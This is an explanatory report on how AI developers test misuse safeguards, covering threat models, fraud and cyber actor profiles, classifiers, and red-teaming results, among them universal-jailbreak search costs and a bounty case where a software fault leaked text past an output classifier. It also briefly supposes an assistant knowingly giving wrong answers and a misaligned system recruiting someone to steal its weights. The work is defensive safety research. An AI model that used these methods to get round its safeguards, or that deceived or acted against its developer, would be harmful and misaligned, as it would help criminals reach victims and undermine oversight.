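# Testing whether AI misuse safeguards hold up: threat modelling, assurance evaluations and the judgement of adequacy

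## What are misuse safeguards, and what would show that they work?

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers use to try to keep people from getting harmful help from their systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, learn from very large bodies of text and code, and the knowledge that makes them useful to a chemist or a network engineer could also help someone plan an attack. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, check who some of their users are, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. A developer that wants to release a model with dangerous abilities needs evidence that these safeguards will withstand people trying to get round them, and producing that evidence has proved to be a technical problem in itself.

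### What counts as misuse

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as harm that a user intentionally causes with an AI system, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that the system itself knowingly causes and its developer did not intend, such as when an assistant gives people confident answers that it "knows" to be wrong. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The paper sets aside structural risks, in which many people and systems interact badly and no single one is at fault.

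This classification sorts risks by adversary, because the adversary determines which kinds of defence might work. Mistakes involve no one looking for gaps to exploit, so ordinary engineering practice (testing, releasing in stages and fixing faults) does much to reduce them. Misuse involves someone who searches for gaps and can keep trying. The categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned system that recruited a criminal to steal its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, would count as both misuse and misalignment. The definition of misuse also depends heavily on what the developer wants, so it is of little help when the developer is content with the harm.

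Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, defines misuse risk more narrowly, as the risk that threat actors will use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The definition covers stolen copies of a model as well as the ones Google runs.

Suppose a fraudster wants a company's public AI assistant to write messages that impersonate a bank and persuade account holders to move their savings, and to supply answers for when a victim grows suspicious. This is far less severe than the mass-casualty attacks that company frameworks mostly address, but it is closer to how people actually misuse AI. Shah and colleagues noted in 2025 that most publicly known misuse involved manipulating information, including deepfakes of politicians and impersonation in scam calls.

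### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

The fraudster needs an account before he can type anything, so identity checks and access limits come first. Shah and colleagues suggest a approach similar to banking, where US law requires institutions to form a reasonable belief about who each customer is ("know your customer"). AI developers could ask people who want dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, for government-issued identification, check lists of known terrorists and review the person's past queries. A developer can then give vetted vaccine researchers a version with fewer restrictions and everyone else the ordinary one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, notes that these checks inconvenience legitimate users and reduce their privacy, and that the checks have to be good enough to stop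 one person from opening many accounts.

The message next reaches an input classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be a request for something harmful. Developers can instruct an ordinary language model to do this, which is quick to set up but slow and expensive at volume, or they can train a dedicated model on examples of permitted and forbidden content. They can also use a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). Probes need almost no extra compute but generally have to be retrained for each new version of the model. Some designs run a small classifier on all traffic and send only the doubtful cases to a larger one. Every design needs a threshold for blocking messages. A stricter threshold lets fewer of the fraudster's requests through but is more likely to block the bank employee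 drafting a fraud warning.

If the message passes, the model itself may decline to help. Developers teach refusal after the main training, either by showing the model examples of suitable refusals or by rewarding the harmless one of two candidate answers. The effect of this training appears to be shallow. Shah and colleagues cite research that describes it as a wrapper around abilities the model still has, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo it. Jailbreaks, which are inputs or procedures that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, require less access than further training does. The history of image recognition suggests that jailbreaks may be hard to prevent. Researchers in that field have written over 9,000 papers on robustness in about a decade, yet someone with full access to an image classifier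 can still easily find inputs that fool it.

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, by filtering the training data or by "unlearning" the knowledge afterwards. Researchers dispute whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. The problem with filtering is that much of the biology an attacker could use is also needed to develop vaccines.

An output classifier then checks the reply. Unlike the input classifier, it has access to the help the model was about to give, and it can run while the model is still writing and cut the answer off. When a classifier flags a problem, the system can block the reply, replace it with a stock response, end the session or pass the conversation to a weaker model. Human reviewers take some of the harder cases. They are slow, and users may reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, but reviewers may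 be harder to fool than software.

The safeguards described so far mostly concern a single exchange. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges, such as a sudden jump in use, log-ins from unexpected places or a user who repeatedly triggers the classifiers. The company can respond with tighter limits, a ban or, in severe cases, a report to the police. Monitoring might catch even a fraudster whose every request looks harmless, provided the company keeps logs.

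Patching comes last. When the developer learns of a jailbreak, perhaps from monitoring or from a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses), it adjusts the classifiers or retrains the model against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such retraining can become a cat-and-mouse game with attackers, and that past fixes may not cover new attacks.

Shah and colleagues argue for using many layers because they should fail in different places. They describe the failures of different detection methods as "somewhat decorrelated", but add that the research they cite on combining such methods had not quantified the benefit. Most of the layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers and account checks, and can train it not to refuse.

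### Why a refusal proves little

Suppose the company tests its assistant by asking for the scam message, and the assistant refuses. This is weak evidence that the safeguard works, because a fraudster can reword the request many times. If 98 of every 100 rewordings fail and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 of them has about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher, because the fraudster learns from each refusal, or lower, because the company may ban him after the tenth.

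The refusal also doesn't show what the model could have done. The model might have written an excellent scam if not for a thin layer of training, or it might have written a clumsy one, in which case the safeguard prevented little. An answer would have been ambiguous too, since a fraudster who already has plenty of working scripts gains little from another. The relevant measure is uplift, which is the increase in the fraudster's chance of causing harm, or in the expected harm, compared with having no access to the system.

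A more credible version of the same inference is that if the developer's own staff tried hard to misuse the system and failed, outsiders will fail too. Shah and colleagues call this argument naive on its own, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the staff did. They suggest giving an advantage to the red team, the people engaged to attack the safeguards. The team could get full knowledge of how the safeguards work, for example, or face a version with looser thresholds. They also want the red team kept separate from the people who built the safeguards, who are likely to overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in building. If attackers with these advantages still need weeks to get usable help, the developer has learned something about evasion cost (the time, money or skill that misuse demands), which a single refusal does not reveal.

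### Could the model do harm, and do the safeguards prevent it?

A developer therefore has to find out how much the model could contribute to serious harm without safeguards and, if it could contribute a lot, whether the safeguards stop people from getting that help. In Shah and colleagues' approach, dangerous capability evaluations test whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming tests whether they are sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same two stages as typical of its members' frameworks.

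A dangerous capability evaluation starts from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger protection. Testers cannot ethically ask an amateur to build a biological weapon, so they pick tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. These may be multiple-choice questions, open questions that experts mark, jobs the model does on a computer with tools, or trials in which people attempt something difficult with and without the model's help. If the tasks are necessary steps towards the harm, failing them is good evidence that the model cannot help much. If the model passes, a real attacker might still fail at the remaining steps.

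A model's failure supports what the literature calls an inability argument: the model lacks the capability, so severe misuse is implausible and heightened safeguards are unnecessary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning and treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk for development and release, because the model should not have the abilities that a severe scenario would require.

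The argument depends on how thoroughly testers draw out the model's abilities. A model can score badly simply because it refuses the test questions, so testers need a version whose abilities the safeguards do not suppress, and they need to give it the tools and prompting that a motivated attacker would use. In one case that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers raised performance on a benchmark of cyber-attack skills by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Testers can always try another technique, and Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort is enough.

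Inability arguments also go out of date. In April 2025 the same authors wrote that, on early evidence, existing frontier models did not meaningfully add to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. That claim covered only the models of the time, and it has to be shown again for each more capable model. Google sets its alert thresholds somewhat below the real ones, aiming to get a warning before a model crosses a real threshold between two rounds of testing.

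Once a model does well on the dangerous tasks, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm, so the argument for safety has to rely on the safeguards. An assurance evaluation tests the system with its safeguards switched on, to find out whether they are strong enough against a stated threat model. The threat model describes who might misuse the system, what harm they might intend, what steps they would take and what resources they would have. Testers can examine each safeguard separately, which makes faults easier to locate, or attack the whole system, which can expose weaknesses that appear only when the parts work together. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, divides the work into five steps. The results feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a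 stated setting. In the fraud example, the safety case might rest on the claim that the classifiers catch requests for bank impersonation, and the red team would try to show that this claim is false.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language comes from other fields. Threat modelling is a standard practice in cybersecurity, and Shah and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard.

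"Assurance evaluation" has a more local history, and its meaning has changed. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, uses the term for tests that a group outside the development team runs for governance and review, on data withheld from the developers. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, contrast these "arm's-length" tests with development evaluations, which model builders run themselves during development. The separation matters because if developers can see the test prompts, the prompts may leak into the training data, or the developers may improve the score without changing the behaviour. In this sense, an assurance evaluation is defined by who runs it and when. It covers matters such as child safety and unfair bias, and need not involve a planned attack. *Gemini 2.5* (2025)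 still uses the term this way.

The link between the term "assurance evaluations" and misuse safeguards comes from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under version 2.0, from February 2025, developers are to assess the robustness of their mitigations "through assurance evaluations and threat modeling research". In version 3.0, from September 2025, "testing (e.g. automated evaluations, red teaming)" replaces "assurance evaluations", while threat modelling research remains. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this wording. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page lists all versions since May 2024.

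### From threat model to decision

That pairing matters because a test result alone doesn't show whether a safeguard is strong enough. Needing forty hours to extract a working scam script is a serious obstacle for a lone swindler who expects to earn a few hundred pounds, but a minor expense for a criminal business with paid staff. So the work begins with a threat model that specifies which of them the company is worried about. People with comparable or better resources then try to misuse the safeguarded assistant, and the test records what they obtain and how much time and money they spend.

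The next step is to estimate the risk by combining the test result with how many such fraudsters there are, how often they would try and how much their victims would lose. Google's 2026 framework also considers the scale of the release, the record of past incidents, and whether other companies' models already offer the same help with weaker protection. Estimating risk is probably the least developed part of the chain. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

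Someone with the authority to block the release then decides whether to release the model, under the company's own rules for how much risk it will accept. The decision is based on the safeguards, attackers and rival models as they were on the day of the test, and all of these change. Google's framework therefore provides for revising the risk assessment, the safety case and the safeguards after release, as incidents and monitoring bring in new information.

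## How is a threat model for AI misuse built?

Fraud is too broad a worry to test safeguards against, so a threat model narrows it to particular people, aims and steps. AI developers have borrowed much of the method for building threat models from computer security.

### What computer security contributed

Engineers who model threats to software usually draw a diagram of it, mark where outsiders can reach it, and list what an attacker might do at each point. An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, sorts such a list by goal. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below, and notes whether each branch needs all of its sub-steps or only one. The analyst then assigns a cost to every step to find the cheapest route, which is usually the one to defend first.

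The "kill chain" puts the steps of an attack in time order. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides a computer network intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and a defender can stop the attack by breaking the chain at any stage. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) points out that schemes of this kind describe what attackers have already done. That suits people investigating a break-in, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to think about people who have not acted yet.

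Engineers can fix a software vulnerability, such as one that lets a stranger read the password file, without taking away anything honest users want, because the program was never meant to behave that way. But an AI model is meant to answer questions such as how finance departments approve payments. The same explanation helps a new accountant and a fraudster, so the developer can't remove it without making the product worse. Whether it does any damage depends on who asked and what they could have found out anyway.

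The harm also happens out of the developer's sight. A network's defenders may be able to watch an intruder through several stages of the kill chain, but an AI developer sees only the conversation and not the phone call a fraudster makes afterwards. A threat model for misuse therefore has to cover both how the fraudster gets past the safeguards and how they use the model's answer to take a victim's money.

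### Choosing the harm and the people

Building a threat model starts with choosing a harm and a scale. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) leaves the harm open, but its hypothetical developer sets a limit on the expected damage, perhaps in deaths or money per year, and has to show that its assistant stays under it. The scale affects which criminals matter. A fraud that brings in £10,000 is a national problem only if many people can repeat it, but even one successful attack is unacceptable if it could kill thousands.

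The UK's AI Security Institute has built a threat model for fraud and cybercrime. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) chose romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which someone impersonates an executive to get an employee to transfer money or hand over information. They chose these crimes because they are common and costly. Romance fraud costs British victims about £106 million a year, and the average loss to CEO fraud is over £10,000. They defined the crime by the offence of fraud by false representation in the Fraud Act 2006. They left out fraud by abuse of position, among other offences, because they thought AI was unlikely to help with it.

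Mai and colleagues then gave each crime three kinds of perpetrator: a loner with few technical skills, a loner who can program or knows about security, and an organised group whose members may specialise. This made nine scenarios. They described the perpetrators by skill and organisation but published no budgets for them. Other researchers have been more exact about money and time, but they disagree with each other. The table compares Clymer and colleagues' novice with two actors from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which deals with cyber-attacks, and one that Zhang quotes from the safety policy of the AI company Magic.

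| Source | Actor | Skill | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| Clymer and colleagues | Novice | Little or no relevant experience | Under $30,000 | More than two weeks |
| Magic, quoted by Zhang | Malicious student | Talented computer science undergraduate | $1 million of computing | Three months |
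| Goemans and colleagues | Moderately resourced nation state | Experts in every part of the field | $1–10 million | Several months |

The spending limits for the amateurs in the first two rows differ thirtyfold. Goemans and colleagues give the same $1,000 budget to their amateur and to a security professional with up to ten years' experience, so in the lower part of their scale skill rises while money stays the same. Either limit for an amateur may be reasonable for its purpose, but a safeguard that holds against one of these amateurs could fail against the other.

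Many company policies are vaguer than this. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' published safety policies and found that some, including those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no threat actor for cyber-attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Two companies can therefore appear to have tested for the same risk when they assumed quite different threat actors.

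Zhang's remedy is a standard form with six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. Zhang based the money and time tiers on records of real attacks, and the others on existing theories and frameworks, such as models of how people acquire skills and how terrorist groups organise. One source for the money tiers is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers have a weaker basis, as Zhang acknowledges. They combine how long terrorists spent planning with how long computer intruders went undetected after breaking in, which are different phases of an attack.

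The form is useful because it separates people whom a single label, such as "moderately capable", would group together. Zhang's examples include a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone over several months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. Another example is a gang of five with better tools and far more money, who know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. The graduate already knows the science, so testers should recruit participants with real expertise and measure how much the model helps them plan. For the gang, testers should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target.

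The tiers are hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the gang's skill with AI as intermediate and its infrastructure as rented, yet the profile puts the gang in the "advanced" tier for skill and in the infrastructure tier for people who own and control their facilities. If the scheme's author can place an actor inconsistently, evaluators at different companies probably will too, and Zhang reports no trial in which several people classified the same actor. The form also covers only what people are able to do, with no row for motive, although a fraudster working for profit will give up once getting past the safeguards costs more than the scam earns, and someone with a cause might carry on.

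### How the actor changes the safeguards

Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as one in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and they assume that nobody succeeds in less time. Their hypothetical developer tailors its safeguards to this novice. Identity checks make it hard for him to open a new account after a ban. The developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably pay, so his budget affects how much the developer has to spend. It also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. Experts in the example judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that lasts one day gains him little. Because his project may take months, the developer allows itself a month to respond if the safeguards start to fail.

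Now suppose the actor is a dozen experienced criminals with $1 million. They could outbid the developer for a jailbreak. Each member could open an account under a real name, so one ban would barely hinder the group. They could divide the questions among themselves to get far more from a day's access, and as experts they would need fewer answers. The same safeguards might then be inadequate even though the model had not changed. The developer would probably have to link suspicious accounts and patch jailbreaks within hours, or restrict the dangerous abilities to customers it had vetted. Clymer and colleagues concede that a one-month grace period is too long if a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every request, would let someone do serious harm within days.

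The choice of actor also affects physical and computer security. In version 3.0 of its framework, quoted by Zhang, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to be capable of the kind of theft that cybercrime syndicates or insiders could attempt. A developer that accepts this argument can protect its model weights less heavily. The argument would no longer hold if the developer decided that a well-funded group would gain as much.

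Clymer and colleagues' safety case rests on a similar judgement. One of its main claims is that the assistant can cause the harm in question only by helping novices along one particular pathway, which it supports with expert assessment of the model's capabilities. If that assessment is wrong and the model also helps skilled groups, the developer could measure its safeguards perfectly and still underestimate the risk.

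### Finding the step that stops people

With an actor in mind, the analyst breaks the crime into steps. Mai and colleagues use six: planning, gathering information about the target, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. In a CEO fraud, the criminal chooses a company and a method, learns who approves payments there, and creates a false identity. The criminal then contacts an employee and tries to get them to send money, adapts to avoid detection, and repeats the scheme on more targets.

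Some steps matter more than others because most attempts at a crime fail at only a few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of amateurs who try CEO fraud produce a workable plan. Half of those build a convincing identity, one in ten of those persuade an employee to pay, and three in ten of those get the money out before the bank recalls it. About 1.35% then succeed (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3). If an AI model gave every amateur a workable plan, the success rate would rise only to 1.5%, because 90% could already produce one. If it instead doubled their chance of persuading the employee, the rate would rise to 2.7%. The steps at which most people now fail are the bottlenecks, and a threat model has to specify which of them the AI makes easier.

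This is often hard to find out. Zhang cites research on biological weapons programmes in which the limiting factor was practical know-how that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. If that is right, a model that recites textbook facts may help with a step that was not holding anyone back. For fraud, Mai and colleagues considered which parts of the crime matter most to its success, and had law enforcement and policy experts review their map of where AI might help. They withheld the detailed map for security reasons, and their published statistical model has no term for the stage of the crime, so readers can see how much the AI systems helped overall but not whether they helped at a bottleneck.

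The main bottleneck can also change. Once AI has made messages convincing, the bank's checks may become the main obstacle, and help with getting past them will matter more. AI can also increase harm without making any single step easier to accomplish, if each attempt takes so little effort that criminals make a hundred times as many. Goemans and colleagues list this as a gap in their template, which counts uplift only when AI raises someone to the level of a more skilled attacker.

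Google uses the same kind of reasoning to decide when a model needs stronger protection. When introducing its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described researching the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then finding the minimum capability a model needs to play a role in them. That level becomes the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) restricts the analysis to the "main foreseeable paths", and Google kept that phrase in April 2026. Suppose the analysts find that amateurs following a certain path nearly always get stuck because they can't work out why something went wrong. The threshold would then be the point at which a model can do that troubleshooting for them. If the analysts are mistaken, and amateurs need only a clear set of instructions, the threshold is too high, and a model could be dangerous for some time before it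 triggered the stronger protections.

### Tasks that can stand in for the crime

To test a model, the analysts turn the steps into proxy tasks that stand in for the real crime. Mai and colleagues wrote an opening request and a follow-up for each of the six stages, making a conversation of twelve questions. They wrote two versions of each conversation, one that stated the criminal purpose and one that disguised it. They fixed all 216 questions across the nine scenarios in advance and put them to fourteen models in various configurations.

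Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first scale measured how usable the material was, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for something ready to use. On this scale, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards, the share scoring 4 or more was 22.5%. The second scale measured whether the model collected information better than a web search would, and 67.5% of replies scored 1 or 2. The disguised questions got more help than the openly criminal ones, scoring an average of 0.86 points higher on the first scale.

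Mai and colleagues conclude that these models gave limited practical help with fraud. That seems fair for text from models of 2025 and earlier, but the headline figure doesn't separate refusal from inability, and only refusal depends on the safeguards holding. The two uncensored models don't settle this, because both were fairly small and neither shows what a leading model would do without its safeguards. The comparison with web search is also weaker than the abstract implies, because no one ran the searches. Mai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they relied on experts' intuition about what a search would find.

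Changing the actor made very little difference to the scores. On the scale of the statistical analysis, the choice of actor shifted usability by up to 0.35, compared with up to 4.82 for the choice of model. Mai and colleagues infer that a model's output depends mainly on the request and little on the skill of the person making it. Actor profiles still matter, because the score measures what the model wrote, and an organised group can do far more than a loner with the same half-finished tool. The fixed questions also prevented the group from using its main advantages, such as trying again in a different way.

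Goemans and colleagues show how a developer could turn a threat model for cyber-attacks into a test. Their template is for an inability argument, which concerns what the model can do without safeguards. They build each "risk model" from an actor, a type of attack and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, so a computer can mark the result. The developer also needs to know how well two groups do on these tasks: non-experts with only an internet search, and people with one to three years of professional experience. The developer would then argue that the AI system does not raise the non-expert to the professional's level.

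They advise starting with the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for AI too. A model might fail to guide a beginner through a whole attack and still save an expert a week on one difficult part of it. The effort evaluators need to bring out the model's abilities also depends on the actor. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough when the actor is unsophisticated. A nation state, however, may have private training data that the evaluators lack.

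In a test of safeguards, the proxies are harmful requests that a red team tries to get the system to answer. Clymer and colleagues want threat-modelling experts to choose a set of requests that represents the pathway. They allow developers to use substitute questions when the real answers would be too dangerous to handle. If the harm has too many routes to cover, they suggest conservative "representative harms", which are tasks that are especially easy or look especially like legitimate work. These might include writing certain kinds of malware. If red teamers can't get the system to help with these tasks, they probably can't get help with the rest of the category either, though the developer should support that inference with experiments or expert judgement.

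The last step in building a threat model is to state its assumptions. Clymer and colleagues assume, for example, that a novice asks the same questions in the same order whether or not safeguards hinder him, and that he gains nothing by asking more than a fixed number a day. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the values so that any error overstates the risk.

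### Can a threat model be trusted?

Criminals may find a pathway the analysts never considered, and the fraud study shows how easily this could happen. Mai and colleagues excluded some offences because they expected AI to be little use for them, and they tested only text, although they note that much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video. Both decisions kept the project manageable, but a finding that AI gives little help with fraud wouldn't cover the kinds of fraud they didn't test.

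Goemans and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing cyber-attacks into conventional ones, which a developer can list and test, and novel ones, which it can't. For the novel ones, they propose watching for new attacks after release, with a plan to revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the system offline. They explain that this could fail because harm could occur before the monitoring catches it, and because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. They describe uncertainty about whether the analysis is complete as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

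Conservative proxies offer some protection against misuse that no one listed. If a safeguard blocks even the mildest request in a category, it will probably block an unlisted variation too. Proxies help less with a harm outside every listed category, because no one will have tested a request of that kind. They can also make an evaluation too cautious, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies for little benefit.

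Another objection is that a few experts supply most of the content. Clymer and colleagues' safety case lists expert assessment as the evidence that the model raises risk through only one pathway, that the test requests are representative and that the risk estimates are conservative. Mai and colleagues consulted law enforcement and policy experts on the stages, scenarios, actors, questions and scoring rules, and then had experts score sample replies. The experts' scores agreed fairly well, with coefficients of 0.85 for usability and 0.76 for information, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people with similar jobs may share blind spots, and police officers, for example, know most about the frauds that victims report.

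The usual response is structured elicitation, in which organisers ask each expert for a separate estimate before any discussion, ask for ranges as well as best guesses, and sometimes weight the experts by how well they do on questions with known answers. Mai and colleagues' workshops had a fixed format of briefing, presentation, group discussion and ranking of changes. This is more disciplined than an informal chat, though open discussion can pull people towards the most confident speaker's view. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose the tasks their own system does badly. Better interviewing won't fix that, but outside reviewers could help, and so could Zhang's proposal that developers record the actor they have in mind before they see any results.

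Much of the information needed for review is secret. Mai and colleagues offer their questions, scoring rules and code to verified researchers on request. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep some attack methods classified, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. A company's own threat models may get no outside check at all. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

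Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of where a weapons project gets stuck would help someone trying to build a weapon. The case for secrecy is much weaker for actor profiles. Saying that a company has planned for a lone amateur with $30,000 and a few months reveals nothing dangerous, and it would let outsiders judge whether the company was worrying about the right people. Zhang suggests a public register of such profiles and the accompanying test results, with sensitive details removed.

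Evidence of real misuse can correct the judgements of both experts and developers. Mai and colleagues used incident databases to develop their scenarios, and matched their six stages to a list of malicious uses of language models drawn from threat intelligence. However, the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* points out that criminals often conceal fraud, and that reports do not always record which model they used or how well existing defences performed. The records also come from crimes attempted with earlier models, so they are least informative about pathways that only a more capable model would open.

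## How is a test of safeguards designed?

Once a threat model has named the people and the harm, testers have to find out whether those people could get what they need from the safeguarded system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. List the safeguards that the released system will have. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep threat actors out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the scheme.
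3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards work. Outsiders should either collect this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute also sees value in showing this justification to outside critics and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

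The order matters. A developer that writes its requirements after seeing the results can choose ones that its safeguards happen to meet.

### Turning a policy into a requirement

For the first step, the institute takes a typical line from a usage policy, "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". This is a rule for users, so no test of the system could show it to be false. The institute rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It also advises developers to add the threat actors they have in mind and their assumptions.

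Goemans and colleagues' template might be filled in for the amateur hacker as follows, with some details invented. The safeguards must stop someone with a technical background, $1,000 and four weeks, but no security training, from getting the assistant to find and exploit weaknesses in a water company's network. The developer assumes that the attacker has one ordinary account, can read everything published about jailbreaks, and has no copy of the model's weights. A red team can then imitate this attacker and try to get the same help from the assistant.

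Even this version is too strict if "stop" is taken literally, because a single useful answer would break the requirement and few systems would pass. The developer still has to say how much help counts as a failure and how many hours of effort would be enough to deter this person. Vague wording may also have legal consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that emerging legislation increasingly treats company safety frameworks as a way to hold developers to account.

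### What each kind of evidence can show

The test that takes the least effort to run is a fixed set of harmful requests, though writing a good set is laborious. Because every system gets the same requests, a developer can compare two models, or one model before and after an update. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber harms. Half are plainly malicious, and the other half state no purpose but ask for technical details with little or no legitimate use. Two specialists rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing what it asked for. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where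 harmful work overlaps more with legitimate work.

A high refusal rate on such a set shows only that the system refuses undisguised harmful requests. All the models that Timm and colleagues tested refused almost every plain chemical and explosives request, yet dozens of jailbreaks worked on some of them. A low refusal rate would be more informative, because it would mean that an attacker needed no skill.

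Automated attackers disguise the requests. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 jailbreaks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations of mostly public techniques. They tested these in three rounds, so that only jailbreaks that did well on a few requests went on to the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This kind of search also measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

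One experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 combinations by hand. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of these were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones, so the success rate rose from about 6% to 77%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from about 2% to 46%. Both searches did best against the same models in the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good way to find where a system is weak, but not to measure how weak it is. Neither search adapted to its target, because methods that learn from each refusal cost too much to run at this scale, so a persistent attacker could still break a system that withstood both.

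Expert red teams can persist through repeated exchanges with a model, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a key difference between red teaming and benchmark tests. However, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, red teaming often covers fewer areas than automated testing, and testers usually try each scenario only once. The institute could run its automated tests within a few days, while full expert red teaming could take several weeks, so it used worrying results from the automated tests to decide where to send the experts. It didn't know how far it could trust the automated tests when they found nothing.

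Testers can also test each component separately. A classifier is easy to test this way, by counting how many harmful messages it catches and how many innocent ones it flags. But such a test can miss faults in how the components work together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which the AI company Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a version of its Claude model guarded by input and output classifiers. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, so a test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through to the user.

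### Writing the requests and choosing the testers

Clymer and colleagues combine several of these methods in one design to measure how long someone would have to spend bypassing the safeguards to get a given number of useful answers.

The test requests should cover every stage of the pathway to harm, in the same proportions as a real attacker's requests. If a criminal planning CEO fraud would ask ten questions about payment procedures for every one about moving the money, the test set should have the same ratio. Experts can estimate these proportions, with help from studies of how people use AI on comparable tasks. The team that builds the safeguards must not see the requests, or it may tune the safeguards to them. A developer that substitutes less dangerous questions has to justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly on both topics. If it trained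 them more thoroughly on the substitute topic, the test would make them look stronger than they are on the real one.

Each request specifies the information a tester must obtain, and she can use any method to get it, such as rewording the question, splitting it up, or assembling an answer from several conversations. She can also start with the requests that look easiest. A real criminal has less freedom because he needs particular answers at particular times, so this rule tends to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Clymer and colleagues accept this because they prefer to err on the side of caution.

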